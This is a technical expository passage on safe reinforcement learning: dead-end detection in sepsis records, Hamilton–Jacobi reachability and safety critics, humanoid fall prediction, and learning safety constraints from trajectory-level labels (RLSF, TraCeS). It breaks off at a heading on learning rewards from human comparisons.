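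Fatemi and colleagues first tried this in Life-Gate, the toy problem with the "death gate". The agent moves around a grid with walls and sees only its own coordinates. In part of the grid, a drift pushes it to the right 40% of the time, whatever it does. The dead ends are further on. There, the agent moves right with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise stays put, until it reaches a death gate.

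The researchers stopped Q-learning before the values had fully settled to test whether the method could tolerate some error. Thresholds of −0.7 for the failure value and 0.7 for the success value separated most dead ends from the other states. Some mistakes remained, including missed dead ends along the top row of the dead-end area. A looser threshold of −0.2 gave an earlier warning, while the agent could still act on it.

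### Patients with sepsis

The hospital study used the records of 19,611 sepsis patients in intensive care in Boston, 1,881 of whom died. Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps. Each step contains 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. A treatment combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

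A single set of measurements doesn't show whether a patient is getting better or worse, just as "at M" didn't include the traveller's speed. Fatemi and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress the history of measurements and treatments into a state. They trained the value networks on three-quarters of the patients and reported results on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Because deaths were rare, they added two final steps from patients who died to every 62 ordinary steps. This gives the networks more examples of death but probably makes their estimates less accurate as probabilities.

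In theory, a dead end has a failure value of −1 and a success value of 0. The thresholds for a red flag were looser, at −0.25 and 0.75, so a flag corresponds to an estimated risk of death of about a quarter or more. The researchers also judged each state by the median value of its 25 treatments rather than the best, because the highest estimate was the most likely to be an error. A state with one effective treatment and 24 bad ones could therefore get a flag. For both reasons, a red flag is better evidence of high risk than of a true dead end.

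The table shows how often both networks raised a red flag at a given time before the end of the record.

| Hours before the end | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors | States flagged, patients who died | States flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

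Flags were rare among survivors, but 78% of the patients who died had no red flag four hours before the end. Staying flagged was more informative than a single flag, since about a third of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The researchers picked the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' values, so the networks may do somewhat worse on new patients.

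The 24-hour row is the source of the paper's claim that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. The study found that the networks flagged 12% of the treatments given to these patients, but nobody has confirmed that the flagged treatments did harm.

The paper also reports a warning 4 to 8 hours ahead. In the introduction, this means ahead of the doctors' interventions. In the detailed results, which compare 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, it means ahead of the first red or yellow flag (a yellow flag has looser thresholds). The estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before that flag, at the same time as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. On that evidence, the doctors were already responding when the values began to fall.

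This timing makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Doctors give more drugs to patients who are getting worse, so heavy treatment and death will occur together in the records even if the treatment helps. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar values and similar clinical severity scores before the turning point, so the groups did not differ from the start. This is a reasonable but partial answer, because a doctor at the bedside may notice things that the 44 measurements leave out.

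Old records also cannot prove that a state is a dead end. If every patient in a certain condition received similar treatment and died, the condition may have been hopeless, or a treatment that nobody tried may have worked. The study also treats the last entry in a dead patient's record as the moment of death, although the patient may have died hours or days later, for example after asking to stop treatment. Some recorded deaths may therefore partly reflect someone's judgement that the case was hopeless. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the networks at a second hospital or ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments. They warn against using the flags to deny anyone care.

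### Chance and the worst case

Control engineers calculated a similar set of states long before this work, but they define it by the worst case instead of by probability. The *backward reachable tube* contains every state from which, under the worst possible disturbances, the system will enter the failure set within some time limit whatever policy it follows. A disturbance is anything the agent doesn't control, such as wind or another driver. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, give the example of a car boxed in by traffic on a highway. The car is inside the tube because it can't avoid a crash if the cars around it swerve inward, but it isn't in a dead end, because in ordinary traffic it probably won't crash.

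The slippery corridor shows the same difference, given enough time for the fall.

| Place | Lowest probability of failure | Dead end | In the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares 1 to 3 | 0 | no | no |
| Square 4 | 0.2 | no | yes |
| Square 5 (ice) | 1 | yes | yes |
| The drop | failure has already happened | no | yes |

Square 4 is in the tube because in the worst case the agent slips. It would still be there if a slip happened once in a million attempts. An engineer who uses the tube needs to know only which disturbances are possible, which is useful when nobody can estimate their probabilities. But the tube doesn't separate a remote danger from a likely one, and if the engineer allows for very large disturbances, it may cover almost everything. (The tube is also the set that a learner recovers when it infers constraints from safe demonstrations.)

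The usual method for calculating the tube is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts from a safety margin h(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the failure set. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur from there on, if the agent acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\,h(s),\ \max_{a}\,\min_{d}\,V(s')\Big\}$$

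Here d is the disturbance and s′ is the next state. Unlike an ordinary value function, which adds up rewards, V depends only on the worst moment of the trajectory. The tube is the set of states where V is zero or negative.

Suppose the margin in the corridor is 5 on square 1, falls to 1 on the ice, and is −1 at the drop. Between squares 3 and 4, the margin falls only from 3 to 2, but the value falls from 3 to −1. The value on the ice is also −1, although the margin there is positive.

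An agent can use this value as a safety filter and pursue its task freely until the value gets close to zero. Some filters then take over completely. Wang and colleagues prefer to rule out only the actions that could lower the value further. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) reports a test on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which learned to control itself in flight without crashing. The filter also moved it away from a strong disturbance that the researchers introduced mid-flight.

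### Learning the worst-case value

That test relied on a very simple model of the aircraft. The exact calculation works on a grid of states, and with 100 points per variable the grid has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. The calculation is infeasible for a robot with dozens of joints, so researchers used reinforcement learning to approximate the value from experience.

The equation above isn't suitable for this, because wrong estimates can keep each other wrong. Suppose the estimate for every square starts at −5. The update for square 1 takes the smaller of its margin, 5, and the best neighbouring estimate, −5, so the result is −5 again. The safe squares would look deadly forever. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this by adding a discount factor. Leaving out the disturbance, their equation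 is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\Big\}$$

With γ = 0.9, the first update for square 1 gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4, and later updates raise it toward the correct value of 5. We can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. If it stops now, the current margin is the final result.

The discount can make a doomed state look safe, because it mixes the current margin into the value, and that margin can be comfortable even when failure is unavoidable. For example, on a longer patch of ice the agent might slide helplessly for k steps, with a margin of 1 throughout and −1 at the end. The discounted value at the start of the slide is 1 − 2γ<sup>k</sup>. With γ = 0.9, this becomes positive once the slide is 7 steps long, and the learner then classifies the starting state as safe although a fall is certain. With γ = 0.99, this takes 69 steps. The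 usual remedy is to raise γ toward 1 during training, although learning gets slower and less stable as γ increases. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, a 2026 paper, argues that some discounted versions change the meaning of the value in this way. It proposes an update rule that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and the rule's results agreed closely with exact calculations in numerical experiments.

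### Danger for this policy and danger for any policy

The values so far are for an agent that does its best to avoid failure from now on. An agent with a task to finish often won't do this. If its policy is to walk right on square 4, it will certainly fall, even though it would fall only one time in five under the safest policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that many methods are too cautious because they judge the safety of states by the policy the agent uses for its task. Early in training that policy performs poorly, so many harmless states look dangerous. The agent then avoids them and never collects the experience that would correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues instead train a separate policy that ignores the reward and only minimises cost, and they judge each state by what that policy could achieve.

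Estimating the danger under the best policy makes sense if a safe policy can take over when needed. Without such a backup, the estimate is too optimistic, and a monitor for a robot already in use should instead estimate whether the robot's present controller will fail. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) calculates a backward reachable tube for one given controller. If that controller isn't safe everywhere, the tube shows from which starting states an operator can still use it.

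### Learning from past catastrophes and human warnings

Some earlier detectors used a classifier instead of the value function to identify danger. Lipton and colleagues trained a "fear model" to predict the probability that a catastrophe was imminent, using the last steps before past catastrophes as examples of danger. They multiplied its output by a constant and subtracted the result from the target in Q-learning. This penalised the agent some steps before the harm, and the fear model retained information about dangers that the main network might otherwise forget.

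The method's weakness is that its labels depend on how close a step was to a catastrophe, not on whether the agent could still have escaped. If the last two squares before each fall are labelled dangerous, square 4 will be included along with the ice. If only the last few frames in Pong are labelled dangerous, the labels will miss critical errors made hundreds of frames earlier. Lipton and colleagues proved limits on how much the penalty can reduce the agent's return, and their method improved results on several Atari games.

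The human-trained Blocker of Saunders and colleagues did not need accidents to learn from, because a person can recognise a dangerous move before anyone makes it, but its accuracy depended on that person's foresight. Neither detector calculated whether escape was still possible. More recent systems usually use a neural network, called a *safety critic*, to estimate some version of the reachability value.

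### Reachability inside a learned model

A safety critic still needs examples of failure, which are expensive to collect on a real robot. One solution is to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and to look for dangerous states inside the model. In an early version of this, Gupta and Hwang trained a neural network to predict how a system's state would change. Because its predictions were inexact, they estimated the largest likely error from held-out data and treated it as a worst-case disturbance. The resulting tube accounts for the model's errors as well as ordinary hazards. But it is only as reliable as the error estimate, and held-out data from safe operation may contain few of the violent motions that precede a crash.

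Newer systems do the calculation on a world model's compressed internal description of camera images and other sensor data. This approach, called a *latent safety filter*, could in principle handle hazards that are hard to express as a distance to an obstacle. *CrossSafe* (2026) applies such a filter across different robot bodies, using a safety critic based on the worst-moment value described above. The critic can't recover information about a danger if the compressed description leaves it out.

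### A humanoid robot that is about to fall

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compare learning from single steps with learning from whole trajectories. They trained safety critics for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, in three simulated tasks: walking on flat ground, walking on rough ground, and avoiding moving obstacles. A random event disturbed the robot at the start of each episode, and the critic had to predict whether the robot would fall or collide. The controller stayed the same throughout, so the critics measured danger under that controller, not under any possible controller.

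The baseline was the discounted one-step method of Fisac and colleagues, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. At the other extreme, a critic trained on full trajectories learned the worst safety reading recorded after each state. λ-Reachability, the researchers' own method, falls between the two. It looks ahead a random number of steps, about 100 on average in the main setting, and takes the worst reading over that stretch. It sometimes also includes the critic's estimate for the state at the end of the stretch, but less often when the stretch is longer.

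This random omission replaces the discount factor. According to the formula in their proof, one full round of updates with these settings brings the estimates about halfway to their final values. With one-step learning and γ = 0.99, a round is only guaranteed to bring them 1% of the way.

The table shows what percentage of the time from the start of an episode to the failure came after the critic's first warning. A score of 100% means that the critic gave a warning at the start of the episode.

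| Method | Flat ground, simulated | Rough ground, simulated | Obstacles, simulated | Balance, real robot | Obstacles, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discounted | 22% | 22% | 23% | 62% | 14% |
| λ-Reachability, about 100 steps | 100% | 98% | 99% | 81% | 74% |
| Full trajectories | 100% | 99% | 100% | 84% | 80% |

On flat ground in simulation, the one-step critic rated 49% of the states that led to failure as safe, compared with 0.2% for λ-Reachability and 0.1% for the full-trajectory critic. A critic that rated every state as unsafe would never make this error, so the accuracy of the estimates matters too. The mean squared error was 1.04 for the one-step critic and 0.09 for λ-Reachability. The gap was much smaller in the simulated obstacle task, where the one-step critic's error was 0.18 and λ-Reachability's was 0.13.

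On the real robot, λ-Reachability still missed 20% of the states that led to a loss of balance and 31% of those that led to a collision. For balance, looking an average of two steps ahead worked slightly better than looking 100 steps ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor readings made the distant future harder to predict. In the obstacle task, where a motion-capture system tracked the thrown balls precisely, the longer horizon worked much better.

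The conditions favoured learning from complete outcomes. Because the controller never changed, a later mistake by some other policy could not make an early state look bad. Each episode also had a clear end, and the researchers assumed that a robot still safe at that point would remain safe. They regard full-trajectory training as a benchmark more than a practical method, because a robot in continuous operation doesn't produce episodes with clear ends. The one-step critic may also have needed more than the 2,000 training updates. The full-trajectory critic had more to learn from than a single outcome per episode, because the simulator supplied a safety reading at every step.

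## Learning from one verdict on a whole trajectory

A simulator gave the humanoid robot's full-trajectory critic a safety reading for every step. People can rarely provide that much detail. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) points out that someone asked to score every state of a self-driving car might refuse or take too long to be useful. Scoring the whole drive once is much easier.

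The learner then receives one verdict per trajectory, which can be a total score or just "accept" or "reject". *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls this *outcome supervision*. The learner still sees every state and action, so it knows what happened at each step, but nobody tells it whether the step was correct. (People can also compare two clips, which the next section covers.)

### Squares that always appear together

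Suppose a log of walks in the corridor gives only the total cost of each walk, and the learner has to work out how much each square costs. The fall costs 1, which we count as the cost of square 5, and the learner already knows that squares 1 to 3 cost nothing. A walk over the edge then gives one equation:

$$c_4 + c_5 = 1$$

The whole cost could belong to the ice, or to square 4, or half to each. A thousand more walks over the edge would only give the same equation. But one walk that turns back at square 4, with a total of 0, shows that c<sub>4</sub> = 0 and therefore c<sub>5</sub> = 1.

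Efroni and colleagues solve the general problem in the same way, with least squares. If d<sub>k</sub>(s,a) counts how often trajectory k contains action a in state s, and V<sub>k</sub> is that trajectory's total, the estimated step rewards are

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r}\ \sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a) - V_k\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)^2$$

The last term, with a small λ, keeps the estimates small and chooses among those that fit the log equally well. If nobody in the log turned back at square 4, this term splits the trajectory's penalty almost equally between the safe square and the ice, so they look equally bad.

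Whether this matters depends on what the agent could do differently. Every policy that steps onto the ice falls, so it makes no difference to the agent whether the cost is assigned to the ice or to the drop. The assignment does matter for squares 4 and 5, because an agent can visit one without the other. A walk that does so would help show which square carries the cost. A safe agent needs to learn that same walk, but a log full of accidents may not include it.

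If the verdict on a trajectory is just the sum of its step rewards, it can't contain more information than those rewards, because a learner that has them can add them up itself. Learning from such verdicts can therefore at best match learning from the step rewards. A verdict can be more informative only if it reflects something the available step rewards leave out, as human judgements often do.

### What the missing detail costs

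Researchers measure the cost of weaker feedback by *regret*, the total return an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. Efroni and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns both the rewards and the environment from episode totals. It adds random noise to its estimated rewards, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and then follows the policy that looks best. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and K episodes, the two rates are

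$$\text{totals only: } S^{2}A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K} \qquad\qquad \text{step rewards: } H\sqrt{SAK}$$

The first is an upper limit for this algorithm, and the second is the best achievable rate with a reward at every step. Both leave out constants and logarithms. Both grow with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. An agent can therefore learn from totals alone.

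The first expression is larger by a factor of S<sup>3/2</sup>A√H, which is about 70 for a corridor with 5 squares, 2 actions and 10-step walks. The real gap may be much smaller, because the upper limit may be loose. A factor of √(SA) comes from choosing an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of the rest is unavoidable.

An accept-or-reject label contains even less information than a total. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that the probability of a good label depends on a weighted sum of the trajectory's features:

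$$\Pr(\text{good}\mid\tau) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

Here φ(τ) lists the features of trajectory τ, and w contains the unknown weights. Regret again grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. The label is not a sum of step rewards, so the best action may depend on what happened earlier. If a referee tolerates a little recklessness but not a lot, a walker who has already been reckless should take more care than a walker on the same square who hasn't. However, the learner has to know in advance which features the referee might consider.

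### When a log of totals is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether totals put a learner at a fundamental disadvantage if it works from a fixed log. Their procedure splits the log in half. It fits step rewards to the totals in one half, uses them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any ordinary offline algorithm. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards predict the return of a policy π to within

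$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

J(π) is the policy's true expected return, J<sub>r̂</sub>(π) is the predicted one, n is the number of trajectories, and |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. C(π) measures how well the log covers the policy. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the log contains that action in that state.

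C(π) compares single steps, so the log doesn't need to contain whole trajectories like those of the new policy, even though the labels apply to whole trajectories. Suppose a path has 20 stages with two actions at each, and both actions lead to the same next stage. The log was collected by choosing actions at random, and the new policy always goes left. Each of its steps is twice as common under the new policy as in the log, so C is 2, even though only about one in a million logged trajectories goes left at every stage.

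Single-step coverage is enough because different trajectories pass through the same states. Suppose doors A and B lead into a junction, exits C and D lead out, and the log contains three of the four routes: A to C, A to D, and B to C. Suppose also that the fitted rewards match all three totals, but the reward for door A is 1 too high. The rewards for both exits must then be 1 too low to make the totals through A correct, and the reward for door B must be 1 too high to make the total from B to C correct. The errors therefore also cancel on the missing route from B to D, and the learner predicts its total correctly.

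In this example, the reward for each step is wrong, but the rewards along every route add up to the correct total. The theorem therefore supports the choice of policy, but it doesn't show that the learner has identified which step was at fault.

The theorem also requires that the true reward function be among those the learner considers and that the Markov property hold. The log must contain the actions the better policy would take, which in the corridor include turning back at square 4. Even under these conditions, the theorem allows for a disadvantage that grows as a power of the trajectory length. As with bootstrapping, the benefit disappears if the state records the full history, because covering the steps is then as hard as covering whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues make this point about language models, where the state is the text so far.

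If the learner can run the environment from any state, it can obtain step rewards in another way. It takes an action, follows a fixed policy to the end, and averages the outcomes over many attempts to estimate the action's value. Jia and colleagues prove that the action's *advantage*, which is its value minus the value of the state under that policy, can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. Using the value alone can mislead the learner, because adding up values along a trajectory counts the same later reward again at every earlier step.

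An agent that collects its own data faces a harder problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs a reasonable number of episodes if some fixed set of data could cover all the policies being considered. But the paper also constructs a problem with two steps per episode where the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward. If the agent sees a reward at each step, the number grows only with the square of the number of features. The environment's behaviour is known in this problem, so the difference comes entirely from the feedback.

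Chen and colleagues also show that an agent can get stuck if it first fits a reward model to the totals and then explores according to that model. In the corridor, an agent that wrongly attributes the penalty to square 4 avoids that square, so it never makes the walk that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm prevents this by choosing rewards and values together, favouring combinations that give the starting state a high value.

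### Giving every step the verdict of its trajectory

Practical methods mostly turn the verdict into a number for each step, so that existing algorithms can use it. A well-known early example is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019 for tasks with delayed rewards. It trains a network to predict the final return from the steps so far, and gives each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction. Suppose half the walkers on square 4 turn back for good and the other half fall. The prediction then drops from −0.5 to −1 when a walker steps onto the ice, so that step receives −0.5. The slide off the edge receives 0, because the prediction was already −1. This approach, called *return decomposition*, needs a numerical return to divide up.

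*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method that learns from safety labels. It assumes that every state-action pair is either safe or unsafe, and that the agent knows how many unsafe steps it may take. The agent has to learn which steps are unsafe. An evaluator watches a trajectory and then labels it in segments, which can be as long as the whole episode. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe step.

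Under this rule, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. Chirra and colleagues could not train a network on that product directly, because it becomes extremely small over long segments. If an untrained network gives each step a probability of 0.5, the product over 500 steps is below 10<sup>−150</sup>. In their test, the training signal either vanished or exploded.

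They therefore use a much cruder rule, which gives every step the label of its segment. The network then solves an ordinary classification problem in which many labels are wrong. But the errors all go in one direction. An unsafe step always has the label "unsafe", because its presence makes the whole segment unsafe. A safe step has a mixture of labels, depending on what else happened in each segment. With enough data, the network's estimate approaches

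$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \frac{\text{appearances in safe segments}}{\text{appearances in safe segments} + \text{appearances in unsafe segments}}$$

RLSF treats a step as unsafe if less than half of its appearances are in trajectories labelled safe. Suppose ten walkers reach square 4 once each, three of them fall, and the evaluator labels whole walks. Square 4 scores 7/10 and counts as safe, while the ice scores 0/3 and counts as unsafe. If seven of the ten had fallen, square 4 would score 3/10, and the agent would wrongly avoid it.

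The ice counts as unsafe here even if the evaluator objects only to the drop, because every walk across the ice ends in a fall. This is the right answer for an agent that has to recognise dead ends, although Chirra and colleagues would call it an overestimate of the cost. Labelling each step would have missed it, so labelling whole trajectories has an advantage here, though RLSF was not designed for it. The advantage disappears if the evaluator labels short segments and the ice and the drop fall into different ones. The rule also can't distinguish a dead end from a safe place where most people happened to make mistakes, or from a harmless state that people usually reach after the damage.

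Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, RLSF never underestimates the cost. A policy that keeps the estimated cost within the limit therefore keeps the true cost within it too, but it may be too cautious. In one task with a large overestimate, the agent did better when the researchers raised the limit. They also found that the agent became too cautious if it kept only a small store of past labels. They suspect the cause is a feedback loop like the trap that Chen and colleagues describe.

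### Which trajectories to label

Labelling every trajectory would take too long, so RLSF sends a trajectory for labelling only when it contains enough states that no labelled trajectory has contained. Exact matches between states are rare, so the method uses a hash function to group similar states and counts visits to each group. The number of requests falls automatically as the agent encounters fewer new states. In one comparison, this rule led to about 1,950 requests and worked better than selecting trajectories at random or by the network's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000 requests.

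In all these experiments, the evaluator was a program with access to the true cost. On seven tasks it gave one label per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, and RLSF needed between about 650 and 4,200 labels. In one of these tasks, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner has to stay below a speed limit. RLSF broke the limit in 0.06% of steps. A baseline that learned to imitate acceptable trajectories broke it in 59%, despite receiving a label for every trajectory. Another baseline never broke the limit but hardly ran, with a return of 257 compared with 2,113 for RLSF.

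One label per episode was not enough for the remaining tasks. In some, the agent had to avoid small obstacles that it touched only briefly, so a single label on a long trajectory gave little indication of which steps were at fault. In the driving tasks, an untrained agent was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, and the learner would have had no safe segments for comparison. Chirra and colleagues labelled every step in both cases. One obstacle task required almost eight million labels, for nearly 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, which is more than a human evaluator could supply.

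### A verdict as a product of credits

RLSF requires a known cost limit, but often nobody can state one. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. An observer can judge the drive without being able to state a cost for each second outside the lane or a limit on the total.

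TraCeS (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety) learns from such judgements without knowing the cost or the limit. Its central assumption is that once a trajectory has broken the constraint, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. The probability that no violation has happened yet can therefore only stay the same or fall as the trajectory continues.

A network gives each step t a *credit* q<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1, and the score of a trajectory is the product of its credits:

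$$\hat p(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} q_t$$

A credit near 1 means that the step hardly changed the chance of a violation so far, and a credit near 0 means that the step probably caused one. The network trains on the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, where y is 1 for an acceptable trajectory and 0 for a violation:

$$L = -\big[\,y\log\hat p(\tau) + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p(\tau))\,\big]$$

This is the same kind of product that Chirra and colleagues found too unstable to train on. Low and colleagues add logarithms instead of multiplying small numbers, and they don't let any credit's logarithm fall below −7. Their network also keeps a running summary of the trajectory, so a credit can depend on what happened earlier. The summary is necessary if the hidden rule allows 25 minor offences, because the 26th may look exactly like the first.

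To train a policy, TraCeS turns each credit q<sub>t</sub> into a *surrogate cost*, −log q<sub>t</sub>. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the credits, so they fit the standard constrained problem. The following table shows the calculation for a three-step trajectory.

| Step | Credit | Score so far | Surrogate cost | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
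| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.23 |

The designer chooses what share d of trajectories should be acceptable. For d = 0.9, the limit on the average total cost is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The total cost of the trajectory in the table is almost twelve times this limit, and nearly all of that cost comes from the third step.

Here the method makes an approximation. The designer wants the average *score* to be at least d, but a standard algorithm can only limit the average *cost*. Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, connects the two:

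$$\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t q_t\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log q_t\Big] \;\ge\; \log d$$

A policy that satisfies the second inequality (the cost limit) has an average score of at least d, but a policy with such a score can still exceed the cost limit. Suppose nine out of ten trajectories have a score of 1 and the tenth is the one in the table. The average score is 0.93, which meets the target of 0.9, but the average cost is 0.123, which exceeds the limit of 0.105.

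The difference is larger when the network is confident. If a violation consists of one step with a cost of 7, the highest allowed, then only 1.5% of trajectories can contain one before the average cost reaches 0.105. Without discounting, a nominal target of 90% would then act like a target of about 98.5%. This errs on the side of safety if the scores are accurate, but the inequality gives no protection if the network has not learned correctly what the evaluator objects to.

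### TraCeS against RLSF and a simple baseline

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks. The hidden rule was that a trajectory's total cost must not exceed 25, and the simulator produced the labels. They compared TraCeS with RLSF, which was given the limit, and a simple baseline, which estimated the limit and a cost for every step at the same time. RLSF's software didn't support the last four tasks. The table shows average costs after training and the average number of labelled trajectories.

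| Task | TraCeS: cost | RLSF: cost | Baseline: cost | TraCeS: trajectories | RLSF: trajectories | Baseline: trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 25.3 | 5,830 | 3,244 | 12,000 |
| PointCircle2 | 19.8 | 2.6 | 22.7 | 5,465 | 3,422 | 12,000 |
| CarCircle1 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 4,005 | 7,479 | 12,000 |
| CarCircle2 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 44.0 | 4,341 | 7,601 | 12,000 |
| Ant | 19.5 | 5.8 | 20.3 | 4,657 | 9,036 | 6,000 |
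| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 0.5 | 99.7 | 2,749 | 4,349 | 6,000 |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 20.4 | 284.2 | 2,993 | 6,690 | 6,000 |
| Walker2d | 24.1 | 0.3 | 16.7 | 5,735 | 15,227 | 6,000 |
| AntRun | 21.4 | – | 33.3 | 6,521 | – | 6,000 |
| BallRun | 24.7 | – | 35.3 | 2,627 | – | 6,000 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | – | 13.3 | 8,832 | – | 6,000 |
| DroneRun | 13.6 | – | 18.1 | 3,494 | – | 6,000 |

TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, RLSF on seven of eight, and the baseline on five of 12. TraCeS needed fewer labelled trajectories than RLSF on six tasks. On the two PointCircle tasks, RLSF needed fewer and had far lower costs. When Low and colleagues limited TraCeS to 3,000 trajectories on those two tasks, its average cost stayed below 25, with slightly less reward on both.

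RLSF often stayed much further below the limit than it had to, as its overestimates would suggest. This didn't always reduce its reward. On Walker2d, RLSF had a higher reward and a much lower cost than TraCeS, though it used almost three times as many labelled trajectories.

Several of TraCeS's averages are close to the limit of 25. The 90% target concerns how many individual trajectories exceed that limit, which an average of 24.7 doesn't show.

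The trajectory counts also understate how much feedback the methods received. In the main tests, the simulator gave a label every 20 steps, or every 5 steps in the four Run tasks, to show whether a violation had happened so far. At 20-step intervals, a 1,000-step trajectory came with 50 labels. The table also leaves out the existing labelled data that the network had trained on beforehand.

A separate test gave TraCeS only a single label at the end of each trajectory, with 5,000 trajectories per task. TraCeS met the cost limit on two of the four tasks, Ant (average cost 16.6) and CarRun (6.2), but exceeded it on AntRun (26.6) and HalfCheetah (50.8). This result is the most directly relevant to learning from final outcomes, and it is considerably weaker than the main result.

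For labelling, TraCeS selects the trajectories whose estimated total cost is most uncertain relative to the size of the estimate. With 1,000 trajectories per task, this kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, while random selection exceeded it on Hopper and BallRun. In a test of wrong labels on four tasks, reversing 5% of the labels raised the cost on Hopper from 18.0 to 33.9, but the other three tasks stayed below 25 even with 10% reversed.

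In a small study, a human evaluator replaced the simulator and labelled trajectories of the HalfCheetah runner, rejecting any in which it fell within 150 steps. Each method trained on 100 labelled trajectories in each of three runs, without any reward for running. Ten new trajectories per run were then checked in the same way by an evaluator who did not know which method had produced them. The runner did not fall in 20 of 30 trajectories (67%) for TraCeS, 15 (50%) for RLSF and 10 (33%) for the baseline. The results varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain, and even with the best method the runner fell in a third of trajectories.

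### Where the blame lands

Low and colleagues checked which steps the network penalized by comparing its surrogate costs with the simulator's true costs. The surrogate costs typically peaked near the point where the total crossed 25, and they were low at steps with no true cost. This shows that the network can find the moment of violation from fairly sparse labels.

But a violation can come later than the mistake that caused it. In the corridor, a label after the step onto the ice would be "no violation yet", because the walker hasn't fallen. The credits up to that point must then stay near 1, and the blame must go to the slide, when the walker can no longer do anything. With a single label at the end, the network could assign the blame to the step onto the ice, the slide or both, because the two always occur together. More frequent labels locate the harm more precisely, but here they shift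 the blame away from the step the walker should have avoided.

TraCeS can still learn to avoid the ice, because it also trains a value function on the surrogate costs. But the cost of the failure then has to propagate back to earlier steps, just as an ordinary per-step cost would. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Low and colleagues used, a cost 300 steps in the future counts for only about 5% of its full size.

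The evaluator could instead judge at each checkpoint whether the agent could still have avoided the harm. TraCeS's central assumption would hold for these labels too, since an agent that has entered a dead end never gets out. The credits would then drop at the step where the agent enters the dead end. Low and colleagues didn't test labels of this kind, which would be harder for the evaluator to give, since recognizing when a runner's fall became inevitable takes more understanding of balance than seeing that the runner has fallen.

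## Human comparisons of short clips, real and imagined

People may be able to say which of two short clips looks better even if they can't say when a runner's fall became inevitable, and they don't have to score either clip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that neural networks can learn complex tasks from such comparisons. Developers later used the same method to fine-tune chatbots.

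### From comparisons to rewards

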